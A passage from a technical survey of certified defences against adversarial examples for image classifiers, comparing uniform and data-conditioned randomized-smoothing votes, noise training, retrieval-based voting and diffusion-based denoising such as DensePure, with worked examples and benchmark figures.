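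Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that this makes guarantees for Scheme B hard to prove, so they assume that the uniform and data-conditioned votes have the same winner in every cell. If the winners differ in some cells, the risk of g rises by at most the share of the data in those cells. Głuch and Urbanke cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues and others as evidence that the winners usually agree. In those experiments, Gaussian smoothing did better than all earlier defences against Euclidean attacks, even though it also ignores the data. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments centred the noise on the input instead of using fixed cells, and the networks had usually trained on noisy images. One has to test whether the two votes agree for a particular trained network.

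### An example on a line

Let the data be uniform on the two intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. The true class is −1 on the first interval and +1 on the second. The classifier f returns −1 on the first interval and +1 everywhere else, so R(f) = 0. We divide the line into cells of width 1 with a random shift.

The data-conditioned vote makes no errors, because the classes are 2 apart and every cell contains data from only one of them. The uniform vote is also correct on the second interval, since f returns +1 throughout the cells there. It can make errors at the two ends of the first interval, where a cell that extends past the end contains some points that f labels −1 and some that it labels +1. If less than half of such a cell lies inside the interval, the majority label is +1 and g misclassifies all the data in that cell.

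The interval is two cells long. If a length w of the cell at its left end lies inside the interval, so does a length 1 − w of the cell at its right end. Unless the two lengths are equal, one is below one half, and g misclassifies that part of the interval. The misclassified length is the smaller of w and 1 − w, which averages 1/4 over a random shift. The data have density 1/4, so the expected risk of g is 1/16, or 6.25%.

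Smaller cells reduce the loss because less data lies in the cells at the ends. With cells of width s, the expected risk is s/16. But smaller cells also put more inputs near a wall, and a share 2t/s of inputs lies within t of one. For attacks shorter than t = 0.01, the sum of s/16 and 2t/s is lowest at s ≈ 0.57, where it is 7.1%. The data-conditioned vote makes no errors even with cells of width 2, and its bound is 1%. With uniform voting, the accuracy of g is a reason to keep the cells small, in addition to the gap between the classes.

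### The effect of dimension

Each direction in which the data fill only half of a cell's width halves their share of its volume. With ten such directions, they fill 1/1024 of the volume, or about 0.1%, and f's answers in the other 99.9% decide the vote. If the data fill 90% of the width in each of seven directions, they fill less than half of the volume. In 3072 dimensions, they would have to fill 99.98% of the width in every direction to fill half of the volume.

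To see the effect on accuracy, we replace each interval in the example with a d-dimensional cube of side 2, keep the gap of 2 between the classes, and use cubes of side 1 as cells. As before, f returns −1 only on the first data cube. An input of class −1 keeps its correct answer only if data fill at least half of its cell. In each direction, the cell is completely inside the data cube for half of the data and sticks out for the other half. The share of the cell that data fill is the product of the shares of its width that they fill in each direction.

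| Dimensions | Expected risk with uniform voting | Risk with data-conditioned voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 0 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 21.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 47.0% | 0 |

With ten dimensions, g is wrong on nearly all of class −1, although f makes no mistakes. Smaller cells would reduce the error here too, but their side must shrink in proportion to 1/d. At d = 3072, keeping the risk at 1% requires a side of about 0.00005, which makes the guaranteed radius about 38,000 times shorter than with the largest cells that the data-conditioned vote allows.

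Image data has a similar problem at the limits of the pixel range. Consider an MNIST image with 500 pixels that are exactly black (value 0). The cell's walls fall at random, so on average half of its width in each of those 500 directions lies below 0, where no image exists. Only about e^(−500) of the cell then consists of possible images. Clipping the cells to the range from 0 to 1 fixes this, but most of the remaining images still have random noise in every pixel, unlike clean digits.

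### A condition that restores the accuracy bound

Głuch and Urbanke do not give a condition on the data under which Scheme B keeps its accuracy. The condition derived here adapts their proof of the accuracy bound and uses the density ratio κ, the largest ratio of the uniform density to the data density within any cell. If the data are spread evenly through every cell, κ is 1. If κ is 2, the data density never falls below half of the cell's average.

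Any part of the cell with a share v of its volume therefore holds at least a share v/κ of its data. This changes only one step of the earlier proof. Let m again be the share of all the data that lies in the cell, a the part of it that we removed to separate the classes, and b the part that f gets wrong. If g returns the class of the remaining data, its errors are still at most a. If g returns the other class, f returned that class on at least half of the cell's volume. That region holds at least m/(2κ) of all the data, so m/(2κ) ≤ a + b, and g's errors are at most m ≤ 2κ(a + b).

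Adding up the cells gives

R(g) ≤ 2κR(f) + 2κS(ε).

At κ = 1 this is the original accuracy bound. (A cruder count, like the one with which Głuch and Urbanke begin their own proof, charges the removed inputs once more and gives R(g) ≤ 2κR(f) + (2κ + 1)S(ε).)

Suppose f errs on 1% of the data and S(ε) is zero. The risk of g is then at most 4% if κ is 2 and at most 20% if κ is 10. If κ is 50, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The factor 2κ cannot be reduced, because f might err on exactly the half of a cell where the density is 1/κ of the average. In that case f misclassifies only 1/(2κ) of the cell's data, but g can misclassify all of it.

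The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example on the line, κ is infinite in the end cells because part of each contains no data, yet g is still right when the data fill most of the cell. We can therefore ignore the emptiest part of each cell, provided its share η of the volume is less than one half. If κ is now the density ratio in the rest of the cell, the factor 2κ becomes 2κ/(1 − 2η). Ignoring a quarter of the volume, for example, gives a factor of 4κ. The factor grows without bound as η approaches one half.

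If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space, they occupy zero volume, so κ is infinite, and it stays infinite whichever permitted part of a cell we ignore. Ball carving has its best robustness guarantee on low-dimensional data, but the uniform vote has no accuracy bound on such data.

### Robust classification needs concentrated data

Data that fill the space would keep κ low but may not allow any robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a classifier has low adversarial risk at a fixed distance, at least one class must have nearly all its data in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If the classes are equally common, this is true of every class.

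This theorem doesn't imply that κ is large, since the data could fill a few cells evenly and leave the rest empty. But the walls are placed at random, and in the example with cubes, their random placement ruined the vote in ten dimensions even though the data were spread evenly over a solid region.

Uneven density has a similar effect. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that when most of the data lie in an exponentially small volume, the highest density grows exponentially with the dimension. A cell with such a peak must be sparse elsewhere. Suppose 99% of a cell's data occupy a thousandth of its volume. The other 1% is then spread over the remaining 99.9% of the volume, so κ is at least 99.9, and a classifier with a risk of 1% gets no guarantee.

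We could instead make an assumption about f. All points of a cell are less than ε apart, so if no perturbation shorter than ε can make f err at x, f returns the correct class throughout the cell. The uniform vote is then unanimous and correct, which gives

R(g) ≤ AR(f, ε)

for every data distribution. But this asks for more than Scheme B delivers, since f would already have to be robust at the full diameter of a cell, while g is certified only up to the nearest wall. In practice, a uniform vote depends on a weaker property that is harder to verify, namely that f is right on most of the volume around most real inputs. For a finished g, we can still use the previous section's unlabelled test of how often f and g disagree.

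### Why symmetric noise cannot repair a linear classifier

A vote that ignores the data can also fail to help when it does no harm. Gaussian smoothing, for instance, leaves a linear classifier unchanged, and Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, show that the same is true of any noise with a mean of zero. If the classifier computes a score a·x + b and returns its sign, averaging the scores of noisy copies of x gives

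a·x + b + a·(mean of the noise).

If the noise has a mean of zero, the last term is zero, even if the shape of the noise differs from input to input. Adapting σ to the input therefore makes no difference either.

Anderson and Sojoudi average scores rather than votes. For a majority vote, noise with a mean of zero is not enough, because rare large moves in one direction can balance frequent small moves in the other. The noise has to be symmetric, so that every move is as likely as its opposite. Then at least half of the noisy copies of x stay on the same side of a flat boundary as x. Gaussian noise and uniform noise on a cube centred at x are both symmetric.

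This matters when the boundary is badly placed. In the example on the line, suppose f returns −1 below −0.9 and +1 above it. It makes no errors, but an attacker can change the answer for an input at −1 by moving it just over 0.1. If the boundary were at 0, no perturbation shorter than 1 would change the answer. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the boundary at −0.9.

Scheme B does move the boundary, because its cells are not centred on the input. When a flat boundary crosses a cube, most of the cube is on the same side as its centre, so g gives the whole cell f's answer at the centre. On the line, this shifts the boundary from −0.9 to the nearer wall of its cell. With cells of width 1, the boundary is equally likely to move towards the gap or into the data, and g has an expected risk of 2%, although f has none. If the boundary were at least half a cell's diameter from all the data, the uniform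 vote would add no errors.

### Biasing the noise towards the data

Anderson and Sojoudi propose locally biased smoothing, which uses labelled examples to decide which way to shift the input. If we knew that the true class of x was +1, the best noise would raise the score as much as possible. With the mean of the noise limited to a length α, the greatest possible gain in the score is α‖a‖ for a Euclidean limit. If the true class were −1, we would lower the score by the same amount. The smoothed score is therefore

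a·x + b + α·y(x)·‖a‖,

where y(x) is the true class, +1 or −1. The best noise always makes the same move, so there is nothing random left to sample.

We don't know the true label y(x) of a new input, so Anderson and Sojoudi replace it with the label of the nearest stored example. Suppose we store an example at −2 with label −1 and another at 2 with label +1. With α = 0.5, the boundary on the line moves from −0.9 to −0.4. With α = 0.9 it reaches 0, the midpoint between the two examples, and a larger α leaves it there. As α grows, the smoothed classifier approaches the nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas Gaussian smoothing approaches a classifier that gives every input the same label as the noise increases.

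The method has an exact certificate that needs no sampling. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the smaller of two distances: from x to the shifted boundary, and from x to the nearest point where the closest stored example could have the other label. At x = −1 with α = 0.9, both distances are 1. If the example nearest to x has the same label that f assigns to x, and x is far from examples of the other class, the radius grows by exactly α. For other inputs the radius may shrink, which Anderson and Sojoudi accept because moving a boundary away from some points brings it closer to others.

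For a neural network with a smooth score, the gradient of the score at x replaces a. The result only approximates an average over noisy inputs, and the certificate requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The defender therefore needs both labelled data and access to the internals of f, neither of which Scheme B requires.

The smoothed classifier always returns either f's answer or the nearest example's, so it can err only where at least one of them errs. Its risk is therefore at most the sum of their risks, a bound that is useful only if the nearest example is usually right. There is no accuracy bound in terms of R(f) alone.

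Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on MNIST with a network that distinguishes eights from other digits, using only ten images as stored examples. As the attacks' perturbations grew, the method's accuracy fell more slowly than that of Gaussian smoothing. However, they designed the attacks against the original network, not the smoothed one, and acknowledge that this may explain part of the apparent robustness. An attacker who knew about the stored examples could also try to change which one is nearest.

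The nearest-neighbour rule seriously limits the method on CIFAR-10, where it classifies only about 35% of clean images correctly. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, note that a network trained on attacked images can classify 50% correctly even under attack. They therefore replace the stored examples with such a robust network and extend the method to more than two classes. Of the ways they tried to combine the two networks, averaging the predicted probabilities worked best, with weight w on the robust network and 1 − w on f.

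The mixture keeps the robust network's answer within a given distance if w is at least one half and the robust network's top class leads every other class by at least (1 − w)/w throughout that distance. With w = 0.8, the lead has to be at least 25 percentage points. That lead contributes at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the mixture, and f, which has a weight of 0.2, can reduce the mixture's lead by at most 0.2. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be as fragile as any ordinary network.

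At this stage the method no longer averages f over nearby points. Its information about the data comes from training the second network, and its certificate is only as good as that network's. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) adds a third network that chooses w for each input. On CIFAR-100, the combined system correctly classified 85.21% of clean images, and 38.72% under a strong standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The second figure is a test result rather than a guarantee, because the proof covers only mixtures with a fixed w.

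## Testing the substitution on trained classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke's evidence for Scheme B is the success of Gaussian smoothing in two 2019 papers, one by Cohen and colleagues and one by Salman and colleagues. Whether that success shows that uniform and data-conditioned votes agree depends on which networks the two groups smoothed.

### The record of Gaussian smoothing

Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, and smoothed both. For each test image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the network's most common prediction and another 100,000 to estimate how often it occurs. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so they tested the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the best result at each radius.

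| Dataset | Certified radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of g without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 43% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 14% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

With a radius of 1, an attacker could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 100 pixels by 25 steps each.

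These were the best certified results of their time, but the competition was weak. No other certified defence could handle ImageNet, and the strongest rival on CIFAR-10 was a training method that left many of the network's weights at zero. Beating that method shows that smoothing was the better defence, but it doesn't show that the Gaussian vote had the same winner as a vote over real data, because the experiment didn't include a vote over real data.

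Certified accuracy has risen since then, for example with Sun and colleagues' method of adapting σ, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes training f on noisy or adversarial examples as a practical requirement of smoothing. Cohen and colleagues met this requirement by adding noise of the same σ to their training images, so we can infer little from their results about an f that someone else trained in the ordinary way.

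### Networks that have never seen noise

Cohen and colleagues explain why ordinary training isn't enough. In high dimensions, almost none of the noise lands close to x, so noisy and natural images occupy practically separate parts of the space. Training a network only on natural images does nothing to ensure that it classifies noisy ones correctly. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports that smoothing such a network directly gives very loose certificates, and therefore puts a denoiser in front of f.

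Mohapatra and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in networks from Cohen and colleagues trained without noise. They report how accuracy varies across classes.

| Dataset | σ | Lowest quarter of classes, at most | Median class | Third quartile | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
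| ImageNet | 0 | 66% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

These figures give upper limits on g's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, eight of the ten classes have an accuracy of zero and neither of the others exceeds 72%, so g is right on at most 14% of images. The noise-trained network reached 77% at the same σ. At σ = 0.50, the limit for g is 20%, and the noise-trained network reached 66%. On ImageNet, the limit for g is 29% at σ = 0.25 and 14% at σ = 0.50, while the noise-trained network reached 67% and 57%.

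An accurate f is therefore not enough for a data-blind vote at these noise levels, and the empirical argument for Scheme B fails for ordinary networks. Scheme B might still work in small cells. If the widest cubes that separate the known CIFAR-10 images have a side of 0.21, a random point in the cell differs from x by about 0.09 in a typical pixel value. The smallest σ that Mohapatra and colleagues tested was 0.12, where the worst class already had an accuracy of zero, so the accuracy of f at 0.09 still needs to be measured.

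### How noise training brings the data back

Noise training also changes what the experiments can show about the data distribution. Suppose we train f on pairs of a noisy input X + V and the true class h(X), where V is Gaussian noise. Many different real inputs z could have produced the same noisy input u, and each is likely in proportion to γ(u − z) · p(z). The classifier that makes the fewest errors on noisy inputs therefore returns the class with the highest score

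∫ 1[h(z) = c] · γ(u − z) · p(z) dz.

This is the data-conditioned score with the true class h in place of f. A network that learned perfectly from noisy images would already output a vote weighted by the data distribution before smoothing.

In the two-disc example, training with noise would replace the fragile f with the classifier that splits the plane along the vertical axis. Gaussian smoothing leaves that classifier unchanged, so g would make no errors. The Gaussian vote succeeds here because training has already put information about the data into f. Real networks only approximate the ideal classifier, but Cohen and colleagues' good results come at least partly from data-conditioned averaging.

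### When does noise training help?

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, show that noise training can also make g less accurate. In their analysis, the effect depends on the interference distance, roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class. Noise training can merge neighbouring regions into one that remains after the vote when this distance is small. When it is large, each region shrinks independently, and training with noise shrinks it further.

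The formula for the noise-trained classifier leaves out the data density p. This is correct only if the density is constant over the distance the noise covers, so the two examples here assume data spread evenly over a wide area.

As an example of the harm, suppose a single disc of radius 1 belongs to class −1 and is surrounded by data of class +1. If f is perfect, a Gaussian vote with σ = 0.5 shrinks the region classified as −1 to a radius of 0.86, as in the two-disc example, and g misclassifies 27% of the disc's data. If f was trained on noise with σ = 0.5, it already returns −1 only within 0.86 of the centre. The vote then shrinks this region to a radius of 0.68, and g misclassifies 54% of the disc's data.

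A one-dimensional example shows the benefit. The data are uniform on a segment of length 10, with class +1 on the intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2] near its middle and class −1 elsewhere. We smooth f by taking a uniform vote over a window of width 4.2 centred on x. The +1 intervals have a total length of 2, which is less than half the window, so even if f is perfect, the smoothed classifier g outputs −1 everywhere. It misclassifies all of class +1, which gives it a risk of 20%.

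If we now train f with uniform noise of up to 0.25 in either direction, it returns +1 on the whole stretch from 0 to 2.2, because the gap between the two intervals is only 0.2 wide and most of the noisy inputs that land in it come from class +1. That stretch covers just over half the window, so the smoothed classifier also returns +1 on it and errs only in the gap, with a risk of 2%. If the gap were 0.3 wide, this training noise would not be enough to make f return +1 there, and the risk would stay at 20%.

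Pal and Sulam trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each network at many other levels. Training with some noise always reduced the risk of g. They take this as a sign that real classes have a small interference distance, but the networks may simply have learned to classify noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. Nobody has an efficient way to measure the interference distance of real data, so we can't yet use the theory to predict whether training with noise will help on a particular data set.

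The two papers also differ on how much noise to train with. Cohen and colleagues found that, with voting noise of 0.50, training at any other level lowered certified accuracy, and that training with too little noise was worse than training with too much. Pal and Sulam found that the best training level need not equal the voting level. They measured ordinary risk rather than certified accuracy and tried more closely spaced levels, so both findings may be right. A user who can retrain f should choose the two noise levels separately, using validation data.

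### Which classes lose

Averaging over noise that doesn't depend on the data can harm a class most when its region is compact, because the noise carries points out of the region in every direction. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that any bounded region with radius R shrinks once σ exceeds R√(c/(2(d − 1))), where c is the number of classes. Unbounded regions can shrink too. With two classes, a region that fits inside a cone shrinks away from the cone's tip when σ is large enough, however wide the cone is. If the region is itself a cone, the shrinkage is proportional to σ.

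One of their calculations shows how far noise training must change f. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every possible image lies within √d/2 of the uniformly grey image. Suppose f returns some class only inside this ball. If σ is 0.708 or more, f returns that class with probability below one half under Gaussian noise around any point, so g cannot certify it anywhere. Yet with σ = 1.00, Cohen and colleagues certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25. The regions where f returns the certified classes must therefore extend far beyond the range of possible pixel values.

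Noise training expands compact classes more than others, because more of their data lie near the boundary. This partly offsets the shrinking, but at high σ the expanded classes may cover most of the space. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to improve the balance by using several noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image at every step. The table gives the accuracy of g on its worst and best classes.

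| σ | 1 noisy copy | 10 noisy copies | 50 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% to 94% | 76% to 96% | 68% to 97% |
| 0.25 | 55% to 90% | 68% to 92% | 48% to 84% |
| 0.50 | 46% to 84% | 51% to 84% | 0% to 87% |
| 1.00 | 22% to 73% | 28% to 74% | 3% to 64% |

Ten copies helped, but by less as σ increased, and fifty copies left some classes with almost no correct answers.

The mean certified radius among correctly classified images can hide such losses. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, this mean grew from 0.34 to 1.80, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 68% to 1%. When Mohapatra and colleagues included misclassified images, assigning each a radius of zero, the mean peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32.

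### Measuring f on perturbed inputs

If f is already trained, the test that needs the fewest queries uses one per labelled input. We take inputs that were not used to train f or choose the cells, and replace each one with a point drawn uniformly from its cell. Let q be the probability that the class f assigns to the new point differs from the true class of the original input.

This number limits the risk of g. If g is wrong at x, the true class of x cannot have won more than half of the cell's volume, so f gives a wrong answer on at least half of it. Each unit of risk in g therefore contributes at least half a unit to q, and

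R(g) ≤ 2q.

The bound holds for every data distribution and any number of classes. It also holds for a Gaussian vote if we add Gaussian noise to each input instead of drawing from its cell. Suppose f is wrong on 120 of 10,000 perturbed inputs. Then, with 95% confidence, q is at most 2.4% and the risk of g is at most 4.8%.

The bound can be pessimistic. In the earlier example on a line with cells of width 1, q averages 8.3% over the random shift, which gives a bound of 16.7%, while the expected risk of g is only 6.25%. We can therefore accept the uniform vote if q is low, but have to test g itself if q is high. The perturbation must match the size of the cells that g will use, because a network may tolerate small noise and fail completely under larger noise.

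### Comparing the two votes

Where a cell contains enough real inputs, we can test Głuch and Urbanke's assumption directly, without labels. We run f on the real inputs in the cell and on points drawn uniformly from it, and check whether f predicts the same class most often in both sets.

If f assigns one class to at least 60% of the cell's data, 150 real inputs are enough to identify that class with 95% confidence. Far fewer are often enough, because f tends to assign the same class to all the data in a small cell. If f assigned a class to no more than half of the cell's data, five randomly drawn inputs would all get that class at most 3.1% of the time.

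The figure to report is the share of the data that falls in cells where the winners differ, because that share limits the added risk and the share of such cells does not.

However, cells with many real inputs are atypical. The data probably fill these cells best, so the two votes are most likely to agree there. Good agreement in them is therefore weak evidence about sparse cells. With the fine partitions needed for images, there may be no cell with even five inputs, in which case we have to rely on labelled data.

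### Measuring the risk of g

The most direct test is to run the finished g on labelled inputs and count its errors. Suppose it makes 300 errors in 10,000 tests. The observed risk is 3%, but the true risk could be higher if the sample happened to be an easy one. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence the true risk is at most

0.03 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) = 0.03 + 0.012,

or about 4.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Cohen and colleagues use for the vote share in their certificates, works with the exact binomial distribution and gives a tighter limit of about 3.3%.

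This recovers an accuracy guarantee, but only after we have built and tested g. Unlike the accuracy bound for data-conditioned voting, the guarantee requires neither S(ε) nor the density ratio κ, and it holds however f behaves away from the data. It covers only the version of g we tested, with its particular partition and stored answers, so if we draw a new partition, we have to test again.

The test inputs must also not have been used to build g. If we try ten cell sizes on the same 10,000 inputs and keep the best, we need a limit that holds for all ten at once. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit of 4.6% instead of 4.2%.

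A Gaussian vote may also abstain when the leading class is not far enough ahead. With σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies per ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 65% of images, wrong on 23% and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69%, wrong on 30% and abstained on 1%. Most of the abstentions became errors when more copies were used, so we should count abstentions as errors or report them separately, and test with the number of copies the deployed system will use.

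We should also count errors for each class. If the 10,000 tests contain 1,000 inputs from each of ten classes, all 300 errors could come from a single class, which would then have a 30% error rate. Even if every class has 30 errors, the limits are looser because each class has a smaller sample. With 95% confidence for all ten classes together, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that each class has a risk of at most 8.1%.

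To cover attacks in Scheme B, we also count a test input as a failure if it lies within the attack distance t of a cell wall. The resulting limit applies to the adversarial risk AR(g, t).

All these limits assume that later inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If 5% of the later inputs come from a new source, such as a different camera, g could be wrong on every one of them, so the limit rises from 4.2% to 9%. Lowering it again would require labelled samples from the new source.

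## Drawing the sample from a search index or a generative model

If a uniform vote fails these tests, the defender needs points near the input that could be real inputs. A training set of 50,000 photographs contains too few of them. The defender can instead search a far larger collection or use a generative model, which produces new images that resemble its training images.

### Voting over retrieved images

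In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) classify an image x by finding its 50 nearest neighbours among up to 50 billion images from a social media site and averaging the class probabilities that f assigns to them. They hypothesize that an attack moves an image away from the set of images that any physical process could produce, so replacing it with real images nearby should undo the attack. This is data-conditioned averaging over a region that expands until it holds 50 real inputs. The method needs no labels, and f can process the whole collection in advance, so classifying a new image takes only a search.

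Dubey and colleagues measure distance between features that a network extracts, not between pixels. They also give more weight to neighbours that f classifies confidently, because some retrieved images show none of the classes. With 50 billion images, this weighting raised accuracy from 39.5% to 42.7% against attacks designed using f itself.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The attacks change each image by 6% of its Euclidean length, and the attacker doesn't know about the search.

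| Collection searched | No attack | Attack designed on f | Attack designed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (f alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr images, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Images with relevant hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Unselected images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

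Each doubling of the collection added a roughly constant number of percentage points. At equal size, images with hashtags matching the ImageNet classes gave 1 to 4 points more than unselected ones. The 50-billion-image collection may also have done worse than the smaller one because it used more heavily compressed features to save storage.

An attacker who knows about the search can alter an image's features so that the search returns the wrong images. Dubey and colleagues found that the defence breaks if this attacker also has the defender's collection. The attack is much weaker with a different collection, and they argue that few attackers could assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. The protection then depends on keeping the collection secret. The defence has no certificate, because a small change to the pixels can move the features far enough to replace all 50 neighbours at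 once.

### Removing noise in one step

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, a clean image x becomes

√α · x + √(1 − α) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a long series of steps. A network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one at every noise level. To generate a picture, we start from pure noise and repeat a small step many times. Each step estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise.

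Apart from the factor √α, these are the noisy images that Gaussian smoothing uses. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise with variance σ² = (1 − α)/α, so for a chosen σ we need the step at which α = 1/(1 + σ²). Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, where distances are twice as large as in the range 0 to 1. We therefore have to halve the certified radius to compare it with results for pixels from 0 to 1.

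Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without retraining either. For each vote, they add noise to x, use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and classify the estimate. On ImageNet they certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 33% for an earlier method with a purpose-built denoiser. Without an attack, their method classified 82.8% of images correctly.

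Part of this gain comes from a better f, trained on a larger collection of images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with extra images reached 63.0% at a radius of 0.5, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. The advantage also disappears when the noise is strong. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the method certified 13.1% of images, while the best network trained for smoothing certified 23.4%.

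Training the diffusion model on many noise levels helps, even though the method uses only one level at a time. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 only and another on the full range of noise levels. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images restored by the first and 72.3% of those restored by the second.

### The average of real images may not be a real image

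The network is trained to minimise squared error, so its ideal output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. One-step denoising therefore classifies an average of images, whereas a data-conditioned vote classifies each image separately and counts the answers.

The two-disc example shows why the order of classifying and averaging matters. Suppose σ = 1 and the noisy input is (−0.25, 0). Class −1 gets 69% of the data-conditioned vote. But the denoiser outputs the average of the possible clean inputs, about (−0.64, 0), which lies in the gap between the discs. There f returns +1, so the prediction again depends on how f behaves away from the data.

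This averaging blurs photographs. Carlini and colleagues compared one-step denoising with a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1, the sampler raised accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% for the classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, but only from 50.8% to 54.0% for the one trained on more images. This fits the idea that blur mainly hurts an f that handles unfamiliar images badly.

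Running the standard sampler once, with fresh noise added at each step, produces sharp pictures but does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues found that it often adds details that weren't in the original and turns the image into something else. At high noise levels, many different photographs could have produced the same noisy image, and the sampler returns only one of them.

### DensePure

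*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) runs the random sampler many times on the same noisy image and takes a majority vote over f's outputs. Its Theorem 3.1, which follows from Bayes' rule, describes the distribution of the samples.

Let u be a noisy image, z a possible clean image, p the density of the data and γ the density of the Gaussian noise. Before we see u, the density of z is p(z). If z is the clean image, the density of the noisy image u is γ(u − z). By Bayes' rule, the density of z given u is

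p(z) · γ(u − z) / ∫ p(z′) · γ(u − z′) dz′.

An exact reverse process produces pairs of clean and noisy images with the same joint distribution as the noising process. If we start it at u, it therefore ends at a random draw from this density. The denominator doesn't depend on z, so the density of a reversed sample is proportional to the data density times a Gaussian kernel centred on u. (The appendix to the paper prints the input scaled by √α in the exponent of the kernel, but the unscaled input in the theorem is correct.)

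The probability that f assigns a reversed sample to class c is then

∫ 1[f(z) = c] · γ(u − z) · p(z) dz / ∫ γ(u − z) · p(z) dz.

The numerator is the data-conditioned score of class c at u, and the denominator is the same for every class. The most common prediction over many reversed samples therefore estimates the distance-weighted data-conditioned vote. The defender does not have to calculate p, and f classifies only images that the data distribution can produce.

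Xiao and colleagues conclude that the vote recovers the true class with high probability if that class has dense enough data near the input. The condition is necessary because a dense misclassified cluster can still outvote its neighbours, as in the hard distribution for distance weighting.

A related theorem in the paper shows how strong the effect of density is. It replaces the vote with the single most probable clean image. Between two candidate images a distance D apart, the boundary lies halfway if they are equally probable. If one is k times as dense as the other, the boundary moves towards the sparser one by

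(σ²/D) · ln k.

With D = 2 and k = 10, the shift is 0.29 at σ = 0.5, so the boundary stays between the two images. At σ = 1, the shift is 1.15, which moves the boundary past the sparser image, so the method would replace even an untouched copy of that image with its denser neighbour.

These results apply to an exact sampler. Xiao and colleagues relate the error of a learned sampler to its training loss, but that loss is an average over typical noisy images and gives little information about the error on the particular image an attacker submits.

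### The algorithm and its cost

To certify an input x, DensePure proceeds as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x.
2. Find the diffusion step at which α is closest to 1/(1 + σ²), and multiply the noisy image by √α.
3. Run the reverse process from there 40 times with different random seeds. Each run takes 10 steps, spread evenly between that starting step and the end of the process.
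4. Classify the 40 results with f and record the most common class as one vote.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, 10,000 times for ImageNet or 100,000 times for CIFAR-10, and calculate the radius from the recorded votes with the usual Gaussian formula.

DensePure runs the diffusion network 400 times for each recorded vote, compared with once for one-step denoising. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics processor, so a certificate took about two minutes. At the same speed per step, DensePure would need up to 13 hours for each image. Xiao and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation and report that 10 runs of two steps each, which need one-twentieth of the computation, still give useful certificates.

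The table compares the two methods using the same diffusion model and classifier. The first two columns of results come from Xiao and colleagues, who tested 500 images from each dataset and reran the one-step method. The last column gives the figures Carlini and colleagues originally reported, from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Certified radius | DensePure | One step, rerun | One step, original |
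|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 76.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 64.6% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
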